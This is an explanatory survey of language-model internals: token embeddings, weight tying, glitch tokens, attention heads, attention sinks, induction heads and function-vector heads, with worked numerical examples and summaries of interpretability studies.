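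The scales overlap heavily. Three combined axes account for 40–55% of the variation in the scores; if the 28 scales were independent, three would account for 11%. The strongest axis runs from bad to good, as it has in surveys of people since the 1950s. The overlap also affects the model's answers. Moving the embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to call winter kind. In the smallest Gemma model, such side effects averaged about ten percentage points for the most closely aligned scales. Later layers therefore use these directions, which the correlations alone could not establish.

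Individual relations are less exact. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) repeated the sum king − man + woman with a language model's embeddings, excluding every token that contained "king", "woman" or "women". Even then, "queen" was among the 40 tokens nearest to the result but was not the nearest.

### How the structure arises in training

*Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) examines when this structure appears, using published snapshots from throughout the training of two models, 153 from Pythia 12B and 186 from OLMo 7B. For each snapshot, it correlates the distances between words with human judgments of similarity and with grammatical categories such as part of speech. Most of these correlations peaked or levelled off within about the first 15% of training. The vectors kept changing long after that,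 and the largest late changes brought rare technical nouns closer to their own plurals.

Pythia's token vectors capture similarity, as between "car" and "truck", better than they capture relatedness, as between "car" and "road". Their distances had a correlation of 0.56 with human ratings for similar pairs and 0.21 for related pairs. For GloVe, an older set of word vectors, the figures were 0.59 and 0.50. The two probably differ because GloVe counts which words occur near each other, as "car" and "road" do, while a model predicts the next token better if its vectors reflect which words could replace each other.

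The mathematics of training points the same way. Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, analyze a very simple model that adds up the embeddings of its input tokens and multiplies the sum by the unembedding matrix. If e_x is the embedding of token x and u_j the unembedding vector of token j, each training step changes e_x in proportion to

r_x × Σ_j [ P(j | x) − Q(j | x) ] u_j

Here r_x is the share of training examples that contain x, P(j | x) is how often j is the right answer in those examples, and Q(j | x) is the average probability the model currently gives j in them. The embedding moves towards the unembedding vectors of tokens that the model underestimates and away from those it overestimates. Early in training, Q depends mostly on which other tokens appear with x. Two tokens that appear with the same other tokens and have the same continuations therefore receive the same updates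 and end up close together.

A real Transformer has many layers between the two matrices, so the formula no longer holds exactly. But Yao and Xu trained models with the design of Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model family, on ordinary text and found that tokens with similar statistics of this kind again had similar embeddings, especially the most similar pairs.

### Two vectors for every token

The unembedding matrix also has one vector per token, which the model uses to compute that token's logit. Some models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which is called weight tying. GPT-2 and RoBERTa do this, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Gemma 3 as another example. Tying saves a lot of memory in a small model, but many larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3, learn two separate matrices. Alibaba's Qwen3 family ties the matrices in models of up to four billion parameters and uses separate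 ones in models of eight billion or more.

With separate matrices, a token's two vectors are nearly at right angles. Guha found this in several open models, and Lopardo and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.012 in a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo, about the same as for two random vectors with that number of dimensions. The two matrices still group tokens in partly similar ways, but along different directions. When Lopardo and colleagues rotated one matrix to fit the other as well as possible, the similarity rose to 0.44, and with an unrestricted linear map it reached 0.57.

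A tied matrix serves as both the input and output matrix, but it resembles a separate output matrix more than a separate input matrix. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied version of OLMo with an untied one. After alignment, the tied matrix had a similarity of 0.72 to the untied output matrix and 0.53 to the untied input matrix. The two versions had somewhat different training data, but a comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia gave the same ranking. This seems to happen because, early in training, the corrections coming from the output are much larger than those that reach the input. When the researchers scaled up the input's share, the bias toward the output matrix shrank.

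This affects how to interpret the evidence about meaning, because RoBERTa and Gemma 3 have tied matrices. Their clusters and axes may result largely from the matrices' use in predicting words. However, Pythia and OLMo have separate matrices, and Papadimitriou and Prince found similar linguistic structure in both.

### A Transformer with no layers

The simplest possible Transformer shows why the two vectors should differ. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, consider a model with no layers at all, which looks up the current token's embedding and multiplies it directly by the unembedding matrix:

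logits = W_U W_E t

W_E contains the embeddings as columns, W_U contains the unembedding vectors as rows, and t picks out the current token. The logit of token j after token i is then just the dot product u_j · e_i, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities P(j | i), as in skip-gram. No information from earlier tokens enters the calculation. For each token i, the training loss is lowest when P(j | i) equals f(j | i), the fraction of times that j follows i in the training text. The ideal vectors therefore satisfy

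u_j · e_i = log f(j | i) + c_i

where c_i is any constant for token i, since the softmax cancels it. Pairs of adjacent tokens are called bigrams, so the best this model can do is reproduce bigram statistics. If "cheese" follows "cream" 20% of the time and "and" follows it 10% of the time, the logit of "cheese" after "cream" should be higher by log 2, or about 0.69.

Even this is usually possible only approximately, because 50,000 tokens form 2.5 billion bigrams, while two matrices with vectors of 768 entries contain just 77 million numbers. Word2vec compresses its table of PMI values in much the same way, but PMI is the same in both directions, while bigrams have an order. "Obama" often follows "Barack", but "Barack" rarely follows "Obama". A tied model with no layers would have to give both continuations the same logit, because e_Obama · e_Barack doesn't depend on the order. It would also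 tend to repeat itself, because a vector's dot product with itself is always positive. Separate matrices avoid both problems, and in a full tied model the layers can correct them.

For the coffee prompt, a model with no layers would use only the embedding of "and", so it would give "sugar" the same probability as after "eggs with salt and". Larger models still contain this predictor, because the original embedding remains part of the sum that reaches the unembedding matrix. Elhage and colleagues call this the direct path. In larger models, the direct path no longer matches the bigram statistics exactly, because the layers also account for many of them. It often seems to cover pairs that no general grammar rule explains, such as "Barack Obama".

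### Words that span several tokens

Many words have no row of their own, so the model has to build a vector for them from their pieces. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) found such vectors at the position of a word's last piece in Llama 2 7B, an older model from Meta. They took the vector from that position and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from the fifth to seventh layers, the model wrote the whole word in up to 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input in training. For 23% of words, no layer's vector worked. The model may have no unified representation of those words, or this method may fail to detect it.

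Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out how the same model joins the pieces. They split words that have their own token and compared the result with the intact word's vector. The split "po|or" gives nearly the same late-layer vector as "poor", but "err|or" does not give the vector for "error". Both splits end in "or", so any difference at that position must come from the first piece. When Busigin and Pinter patched the second layer's attention output from successful splits into failed ones with the same ending, the result moved on average 53% of the way towards the successful word.

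The next test used pairs with the same beginning, such as "fo|lder", which works, and "fo|od", which doesn't. Now patching the attention output achieved only 1%, while patching the feed-forward layer's output achieved 53%. So attention brings a signal about the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward layer combines the two. The same two steps appeared in twelve models, though some spread them over as many as ten layers. Longer words may go through intermediate stages. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to assemble the beginning of a word before the whole.

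Where a word is split into tokens matters a great deal. Llama 2 handles "ad|vanced" almost exactly like "advanced", but after "advance|d" its likely continuations include "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

### Rare tokens

Even when a token has its own row, that row may contain little learned information. Developers build the vocabulary before training, and some of its entries hardly ever occur in the training text. In Yao and Xu's formula, such a token has a tiny r_x, so its embedding barely moves from its random starting values. Papadimitriou and Prince found traces of those values even among the 1,000 most common words, and only the top 100 had lost them completely.

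Glitch tokens are tokens that a model handles wrongly, and *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes them to too few occurrences in training. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed automatic ways to find under-trained tokens. *MUTANT* (2025) describes one such test, in which researchers add dummy tokens that never occur in the training text and average their embeddings after training. Real tokens with embeddings close to this average are suspected of being under-trained. The test makes sense for a tied matrix, where even the rows of unused tokens change in training. The softmax gives every token some probability, so training lowers the probability of unused tokens by pushing their rows in much the same direction.

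Glitch tokens remain common. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked models to repeat each token in their vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. At least one test failed for 17% of tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 12% in the newer Qwen3.8-27B. These figures probably overstate the number of under-trained embeddings, since a model may miscount the letters of a token it otherwise handles well. The token "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, is a clearer example. Given this single token, a model described a game about building forts, but given "fort awesome", it described the library.

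Tang and colleagues repaired glitch tokens without changing any weights. Their program replaces each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text, and the model then joins the pieces. This fixed 85% of glitch tokens across ten models, which suggests that the models could often handle the text and that the problem was the token used to represent it.

### One vector for every sentence

The main limitation of an embedding is that it stays the same in every sentence, and more training data would not change that. "Bank" has the same embedding in "they fished from the bank" as in "they borrowed from the bank", so a Transformer with no layers would predict the same next token after both. To tell them apart, the model must use attention to bring information from "fished" or "borrowed" to the position of "bank".

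## How does attention bring context into a token's vector?

An attention head computes three vectors at every position from the residual stream there. If x_i is the vector at position i, after normalisation, then

query q_i = W_Q x_i, key k_i = W_K x_i, value v_i = W_V x_i

where W_Q, W_K and W_V are matrices of trained weights. In the smallest GPT-2, x_i has 768 entries and each of the three new vectors has 64. The head then computes

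score s_ij = q_i · k_j / √64

weight a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_l exp(s_il)

output h_i = W_O Σ_j a_ij v_j

with all sums running over position i and the positions before it. The score compares the query at the current position with the key at position j. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which the head uses to average the values. A fourth matrix, W_O, converts the average back into a vector of 768 entries, which the model adds to the residual stream at position i.

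This example uses the phrase "The river bank" and a made-up head whose vectors have four entries instead of 64, so the divisor is √4 = 2. The query at "bank" is (2, 0, 1, 0).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| river | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.79 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| bank | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |

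The exponentials of the scores are 1, 7.39 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 9.39, gives the weights. The weighted average of the values is about (0.84, 0.05, 0, 0), so the head mostly adds the value of "river" to the vector at "bank". If the first entry stands for water and the second for money, the vector at "bank" now fits the riverside meaning of the word.

Dividing by √64 keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of queries and keys have a typical size of 1 and vary independently, a sum of 64 products has a typical size of 8. A token whose score is 8 higher than another's gets about 3,000 times the weight. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the softmax then hardly responds to small changes in the scores, which leaves almost no signal for training.

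The causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones. In practice, the program computes scores for all pairs of tokens and sets those for later tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into zero. Training requires the mask because the model predicts the next token at every position at once, and without the mask it could copy the answer from the text. Word order therefore determines which context a vector can receive. In "The bank of the river", the vector at "bank" never receives anything from "river", and only the vectors at "river" and later positions can combine the two.

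### Where a head looks and what it copies

Queries, keys and values are convenient for computing attention but not for understanding it. Elhage and colleagues inserted their definitions into the formula and left out the scaling factor:

s_ij = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

h_i = Σ_j a_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

This leaves two matrix products. The QK circuit, W_Qᵀ W_K, determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV circuit, W_O W_V, determines what it copies from them. A different OV circuit could make our example head copy the fact that "river" is singular without changing the attention weight of 0.79. In GPT-2, both products are 768 × 768 matrices with a rank of at most 64, so each head reads from and writes to only a small part of the residual stream.

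Researchers use this split to study one half at a time. They run the model once and store the attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. In a model with only attention layers and no normalisation, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens, so researchers can calculate each head's contribution by matrix multiplication.

The split also causes errors in small models. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "in" or "at" back to "keep" and raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". This helps the model predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But the OV circuit receives only the vector for "keep", whichever preposition comes later, so the same heads also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

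Each head's output is a separate term in the residual stream, although the usual description of the Transformer hides this. It stacks the weighted averages r₁, r₂, … from all heads into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix. If we cut the matrix into one block per head, the product becomes

W_O¹ r₁ + W_O² r₂ + W_O³ r₃ + …

Each head's term is independent of the other heads in the same layer, so a researcher can remove one head without changing the other heads' terms in that layer. Heads in later layers do depend on the removed head, because their input is a stream that includes its output.

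### How position enters

The formula so far ignores the order of the earlier tokens. At "and", a first-layer head would produce the same output for "salt, pepper and" as for "pepper, salt and". GPT-2 solves this by adding a trained vector for each token's position to its embedding. Llama and many later models instead use rotary position encoding, which changes the queries and keys inside each head.

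Rotary encoding divides the entries of a query or key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose a pair turns by θ per position, and the key was ahead of the query by an angle φ before the rotation. For a query at position i and a key at position j, this pair contributes

|q| |k| cos((i − j)θ − φ)

to the dot product. Only the distance i − j matters, so the head can treat two neighbouring words the same way anywhere in the text. With θ = φ = 30°, the contribution is largest for the token directly before the current one. It falls to 87% of that for the current token and for the one two places back, and to zero four places back. The peak returns at a distance of 13 tokens, because twelve steps of 30° make a full turn, but other pairs turn at other speeds and remove the ambiguity. In the original design, the fastest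 pair turns by about 57° per token and the slowest by less than a hundredth of a degree, so the slow pairs can compare content almost regardless of distance.

Rotary encoding does not rotate the values, so position affects which tokens a head attends to but has no direct effect on what the head copies from them. The rotation makes the QK circuit harder to analyze, because the matrix that connects two tokens is different for every distance between them.

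### Why so much attention goes to the first token

In trained language models, many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers noticed this token, which they call an attention sink, when they tried to save memory on long streams of text by storing keys and values for only the most recent tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by orders of magnitude as soon as the first few tokens dropped out of storage, and that keeping just four of them solved the problem.

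The usual explanation is that attention weights have to add up to one, even when no token is relevant to a head. Suppose a special start token comes before "The river bank", with a score of 5 at "bank" and a value close to zero. Since e⁵ is about 148, the start token gets 94% of the weight, and "river" gets less than 5%. The head adds only about 6% of what it added before, so it is almost switched off. Consistent with this, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token has unusually short values. Its keys are short too, but their direction still gives them high scores.

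*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a simple task in which a head must act when a trigger token appears and do nothing otherwise. It proves that any one-layer softmax model that solves this task almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the start token wherever there is no trigger. With ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to one, the model doesn't need a sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that doing nothing is useful because it keeps a deep model from mixing the tokens' vectors too much.

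*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how heads recognise the first token in Llama and Qwen models. Because of the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layers apply the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt. This moves its vector towards a particular direction. One or two early feed-forward layers respond to that direction by raising a few of the vector's entries into the thousands. Normalisation then shrinks the vector, leaving all but those few entries negligible. The result is nearly the same vector for any first token, so a head can learn to give its key a high score. At least 98% of the vocabulary triggered the huge entries when placed first. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly moved from their starting values.

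*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) concludes from similar observations that these huge activations cause the sinks, and that the softmax does not. Sun and colleagues tested the connection by training models of seven billion parameters with different designs. The sink ratio in the table measures how common sinks are among the heads:

| Design | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
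|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 45% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function | 61% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Heads with 8 entries instead of 128 | 4% | 291 | 11.3 |

The two middle designs have sinks without the huge activations, so those activations are only one way of marking the first token. Sinks nearly vanished with very small heads, probably because these have too few dimensions to separate the first token's key from the others, but the predictions got worse. Adding a gate, which multiplies each head's output by a factor computed from the current vector, worked better. The gate can switch a head off directly, and in this design the sinks disappeared with little increase in perplexity.

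Another remedy adds a trained number to the denominator of the softmax, so that the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. This has worked less well. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token remained the main sink in some heads, and MiniMax left the extra number out of its final design. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the first token can still draw substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which includes such a number. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) found a similar concentration in Mamba models, which have no softmax attention, so the softmax may not be the only cause.

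A sink doesn't necessarily mean that a head is idle. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in models that process images. Some had values close to zero, while others had values of normal size and added the same vector to every position. The two kinds look identical in a plot of attention weights. In a language model, the first token cannot collect information from the rest of the prompt, so a sink there could only add a vector that doesn't depend on it. Sinks at later tokens, such as full stops, don't have this limit.

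### What individual heads do

Some heads have an attention pattern that is easy to see in a plot. Previous-token heads, found in many models, attend to the token directly before the current one. They are part of the circuit for the Mary and John sentence and of the induction mechanism described in the next section. Related heads attend only to earlier pieces of the same word, which fits Busigin and Pinter's finding that attention brings a signal about "po" to the second half of "po|or".

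In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined heads that act as previous-token heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about "Aunt Sally", these heads carried information from "Aunt" to "Sally". Their attention scores came mainly from a match between a feature for first names at "Sally" and a feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the word before. A head's attention may therefore depend partly on content even when it seems to depend on position, although this analysis didn't measure the effect of position.

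Syntactic heads connect grammatically related words. In BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, Clark and colleagues (2019) found one head that linked verbs to their objects, such as "baked" to "cake", and another that linked "her" to "lawyer". Ferrando and colleagues cite later work in which such heads appeared suddenly during training and were crucial for the linguistic abilities that developed afterwards.

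Retrieval heads fetch an answer that is already in the text. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Some heads attended from the end of the prompt to the tokens of option B, 1945, because those tokens had a "correct answer" feature. They then weakened this feature at option B and added it to a wrong option, which changed the model's answer. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked at one of these heads on ordinary text and found that multiple-choice questions were a tiny part of what it does. It seems to copy whatever the model has marked as relevant to what comes next, for example in a dialogue between two speakers.

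Other heads do several unrelated things. Luger and colleagues describe one in the same model that attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from one line break to the previous one. An earlier study had described only its attention between line breaks, which help the model track line width. When the head processes years, it attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Such mixtures are common. In a study of GPT-2 that Ferrando and colleagues cite, only about 10% of heads appeared to have a single task.

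### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Attention weights are easy to plot, and for years many researchers treated these plots as explanations of a model's predictions. If a model attended strongly to "terrible" in a film review, that word seemed to explain why it classified the review as negative. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces the dispute that followed. Jain and Wallace (2019) showed that very different attention weights could often give the same prediction, so the observed weights could not be the only explanation. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing the tokens with the most attention often had little effect on the prediction, while removing others sometimes changed it a lot.

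Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that a prediction can have more than one explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each input, which doesn't show that a trained model would ever produce them. They distinguished plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe what the model computes, and an attention plot can be plausible without being faithful.

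These experiments used small recurrent networks with a single attention layer, and the case against reading the weights directly is stronger for a Transformer. In the start-token example, the token with 94% of the weight contributed almost nothing because its value was close to zero. Multiplying each weight by the length of the vector that the head copies corrects for such small values. Even with this correction, attention to a position is not the same as attention to the word there, because after a few layers the vector at that position contains information from many earlier tokens.

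Researchers now test attention patterns by intervening on heads. Michel and colleagues (2019) removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most removals made little difference, and that the heads with the highest attention weights were not always the important ones. But removal can also mislead. Kamath and colleagues had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads to stop Claude from repeating a name, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the remaining heads, which suggests that the others had been compensating. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes many of the heads that attend to the start token, an attention sink, as largely redundant, yet deleting the token can badly damage a model that has learned to rely on it.

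### Why a head attends where it does

Intervening on a head shows that it matters, but not why it chose one token over another. The QK circuit makes this question manageable because the score is linear in each of the two vectors. If we write the vector at the current position as a sum of features f with strengths c_f, and the vector at the earlier position as a sum of features g with strengths d_g, the score becomes

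s_ij = Σ_f Σ_g c_f d_g (fᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K g) + remainder

Each term shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. The remainder covers constants and whatever the features miss. Kamath and colleagues obtained the features with sparse autoencoders, which are explained in the section on feed-forward layers.

Researchers asked Claude whether the colour of a banana is yellow and found two groups of heads that attend from the colour word back to "banana". One group attends when the colour fits and the other when it doesn't, and each writes a corresponding signal into the residual stream. The researchers had expected the model to recall the right colour and compare it with the one in the question. When they weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

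The method explains scores one pair of tokens at a time, but the attention weights also depend on the scores of all the other tokens. The method also depends on the quality of the features. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look directly for small sets of directions in which queries and keys match. In large models, they found some for categories of meaning and others for binding (keeping track of which things in a text belong together). In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace whole circuits by working out why each head attends where it does.

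Luger and colleagues used several of these techniques on a head whose behavior at first made no sense. It attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did. They wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one foreign city among them. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The QK circuit gives a country a low score with its own cities, so the foreign city gets more attention.

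One of the head's strongest examples still didn't seem to fit. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87, though "a" has nothing to do with either country. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features into the vector for "a", and the later head read them there.

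## How does a model continue a pattern it has just seen?

If a story introduces a man called Velm Tarrow and a later sentence begins with "Velm", a language model will usually give "Tarrow" a high probability. The name is invented, so the model must take it from the prompt, not from training. The best-understood mechanism for this needs two attention heads, one that writes information into a vector and one in a later layer that reads it, as in the Zambia example.

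### What one layer can do

In a model with a single attention layer, each head attends from the current token B to an earlier token A, and the information it copies from A changes the logit of a possible next token C. Elhage and colleagues call this three-token rule, "A … B, then C", a skip-trigram because any number of tokens may separate A from B. One rule in their models raises the logit of "nes" after "K" if "Israel" came earlier, which helps to spell "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

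They read these rules from the weights. Multiplying a head's QK and OV circuits by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives two tables, each with about 2.5 billion entries. One table contains the attention score for every pair of B and A. The other contains the effect of every A on the logit of every C. The largest entries showed that most heads mainly copy. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads tended to raise the logit of whatever token they attended to.

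The split into two tables, which causes errors like "keep in bay", also limits copying. A head will attend from "Velm" to "Tarrow" only if it learned in training that "Tarrow" is likely to follow "Velm", and it can't have learned that about invented names. A head that copied all earlier tokens at every position would make "Tarrow" more likely after "Velm", but also after words like "the".

### How an induction head works

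In a model with two layers, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. The information can enter the later head through its queries or keys, which changes where the head attends, or through its values, which changes what it copies. Composition through values lets two heads move information in two steps, for example to fetch the subject of the previous clause. But in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, only composition through keys was substantial, and it always involved the same first-layer head. They used the term "induction heads" for the second-layer heads that use this head's output. Barez and colleagues still use induction heads as a recurring case study in their 2026 survey.

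Take the prompt "Velm Tarrow smiled. Velm" and assume that each word is one token. The first-layer head is a previous-token head, so at every position it writes down which token came just before. The induction head computes its query from the current token, "Velm", and its keys from what the first head wrote. With made-up scores, this gives:

| Token | Previous token, as written by the first head | Score | Attention weight |
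|---|---|---|---|
| Velm | none | 0 | 0.002 |
| Tarrow | Velm | 6 | 0.990 |
| smiled | Tarrow | 0 | 0.002 |
| . | smiled | 0 | 0.002 |
| Velm | . | 0 | 0.002 |

The only match is at "Tarrow", because "Velm" came just before it. The head's OV circuit then copies "Tarrow" to the output. Suppose full attention to a token adds 8 to that token's logit. With an attention weight of 0.99, the logit of "Tarrow" rises by 0.99 × 8 = 7.92, which multiplies its odds by about 2,750. If its probability would have been 0.1% without this head, it is now about 73%.

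In matrix form, the key at position j includes the output of the previous-token head, so the score contains the term

x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) (W_O′ W_V′) x_{j−1}

where the primes mark the weights of the previous-token head. This term compares the current token with the one before position j. For induction, the product of the four matrices must give a high score when the two tokens are the same, and the OV circuit must raise the logit of the token it copies. Elhage and colleagues calculated both properties from the weights, and all the induction heads in their model had them.

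The rule works for any tokens, so the researchers also tested it on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language could not help. The heads still attended to the right places. When the current token has not occurred before, the heads use the first token as an attention sink.

GPT-2 seems to have a second way to continue a pattern, which uses its position vectors. An earlier head attends from the second "Velm" to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. Models with rotary encoding have no such vectors, so they can't use this method.

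### The case for induction heads in 2022

Repeating a name is a simple case of in-context learning, which means using information in the prompt to make better predictions without changing the weights. Researchers measure it in two ways. One is a few-shot test, in which the prompt contains several solved examples of a task and one unsolved one, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and the model has to answer "Cairo". The other is to measure how much better the model predicts tokens late in an ordinary text than early ones.

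*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) used the second method. The loss at a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The score, now often called the token-loss difference, is the average loss at the 50th token minus the average loss at the 500th. (The paper subtracts in the other order, so its scores are negative.) A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as high a probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

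They followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, the difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text, or somewhat earlier in the small models. Induction heads formed at the same time, and the training loss briefly fell faster, leaving a visible bump in its curve. On the first page of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at completing "Dursley" when the name came up again. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier cases of "Mrs".

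Two things that happen together may have a common cause. Perhaps models learn at that point to compose heads in general, and induction is just one result. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the token before it:

new key at j = α × key at j + (1 − α) × key at j−1

where α is a trained number between 0 and 1 for each head. This makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change went through the jump, which they otherwise never did, and two-layer models went through it earlier.

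They also ablated heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in total. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. The evidence was weaker in small models with feed-forward layers, because those layers can interact with the heads. They did not ablate heads in the large models, and had only about 15 snapshots of each one's training.

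For the large models, Olsson and colleagues relied on the timing of the jump, the similarity to small models and some examples. One induction head in the 13-billion-parameter model also attended to matching words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another handled a list of word pairs labelled by type. A month with an animal ("March snake") was labelled 0, a month with a fruit ("June grape") 1, a colour with an animal 2 and a colour with a fruit 3. The head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type, even when they shared no words with the current line. Olsson and colleagues suggested that such heads apply the same rule to more abstract features, matching words of the same kind instead of identical ones. They hypothesised that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of every size, but called their evidence for large models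 correlational.

One of their own results already suggested that the measure was missing something. After the jump, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was about the same for a two-layer model as for the one with 13 billion parameters. The large models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the measure leaves out.

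### Heads that carry a task

An induction head that only does literal copying can't output "Cairo", because the word isn't in the prompt. The model has to infer from the examples that the task is to name capitals. Todd et al. and Hendel et al. independently found that models represent such a task as a vector, now called a function vector, which particular attention heads write into the residual stream.

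Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, describe how to find these heads. The researcher averages a head's output over many prompts for one task, then shuffles the answers in the examples ("Greece: Beijing, China: Athens") so that they no longer show what the task is. The head's score is

P(right answer, shuffled prompt with the head's average output inserted) − P(right answer, shuffled prompt)

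A high score means the head's output gives later layers information about which task to perform. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. When Yin and Steinhardt added it to the residual stream a third of the way through the network, most models recovered most of the accuracy they had lost through shuffling.

### Heads that copy meanings

Other heads copy whole words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for these heads using words that span several tokens, such as "w|ax|wing". They patched the output of one head at a time, at the position just before the word, and measured the probability of the word's second token. A head that raises the probability of "ax" before the model has reached "w" probably carries the whole word. These concept induction heads attend to the last token of a word, where the model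 assembles a vector for the whole word, while ordinary induction heads attend to the next token to be copied.

Ablating the two kinds of head impaired different tasks. Without its ordinary induction heads, Llama 2 7B could no longer copy random tokens, but it could still translate lists of words. Without its concept heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy random tokens. It could copy English words with either kind removed. When asked to copy whole passages with 32 ordinary induction heads removed, Llama 2 began to paraphrase, and Llama 3 8B replaced a loop in Python code with a shorter equivalent expression. The separation was less clear in Pythia.

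The concept heads seem to carry meanings that don't depend on the language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 such heads from a prompt for translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt for translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama 2 then wrote the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. The roles overlap somewhat, since in both Llama models the strongest concept head was also the strongest function-vector head.

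### Which heads matter for learning from examples?

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads of each kind overlapped little or not at all, but function-vector heads still had higher induction scores than about 90% of all heads. Ablating induction heads can therefore also remove some function-vector heads, which carry information about the task. To avoid this, they spared the top function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa.

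In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced few-shot accuracy barely more than removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads reduced it a lot. In most of the models, however, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did. The 2022 result and the new one can both be right because they measure different abilities.

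In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) report a result that seems to conflict with this. They trained models with up to a billion parameters and ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. Few-shot accuracy fell by 15–23% of its original value, while removing random heads changed it by between −4% and +17%. But they chose the heads by induction score alone, so some may also have carried function vectors. A model can also solve some of their tasks, such as choosing an item from a list, by copying. Yin and Steinhardt had also found that the two kinds of head matter about equally in the smallest model they tested. The conflict is therefore probably smaller than it looks, though nobody has repeated the experiment without the heads that may do both jobs.

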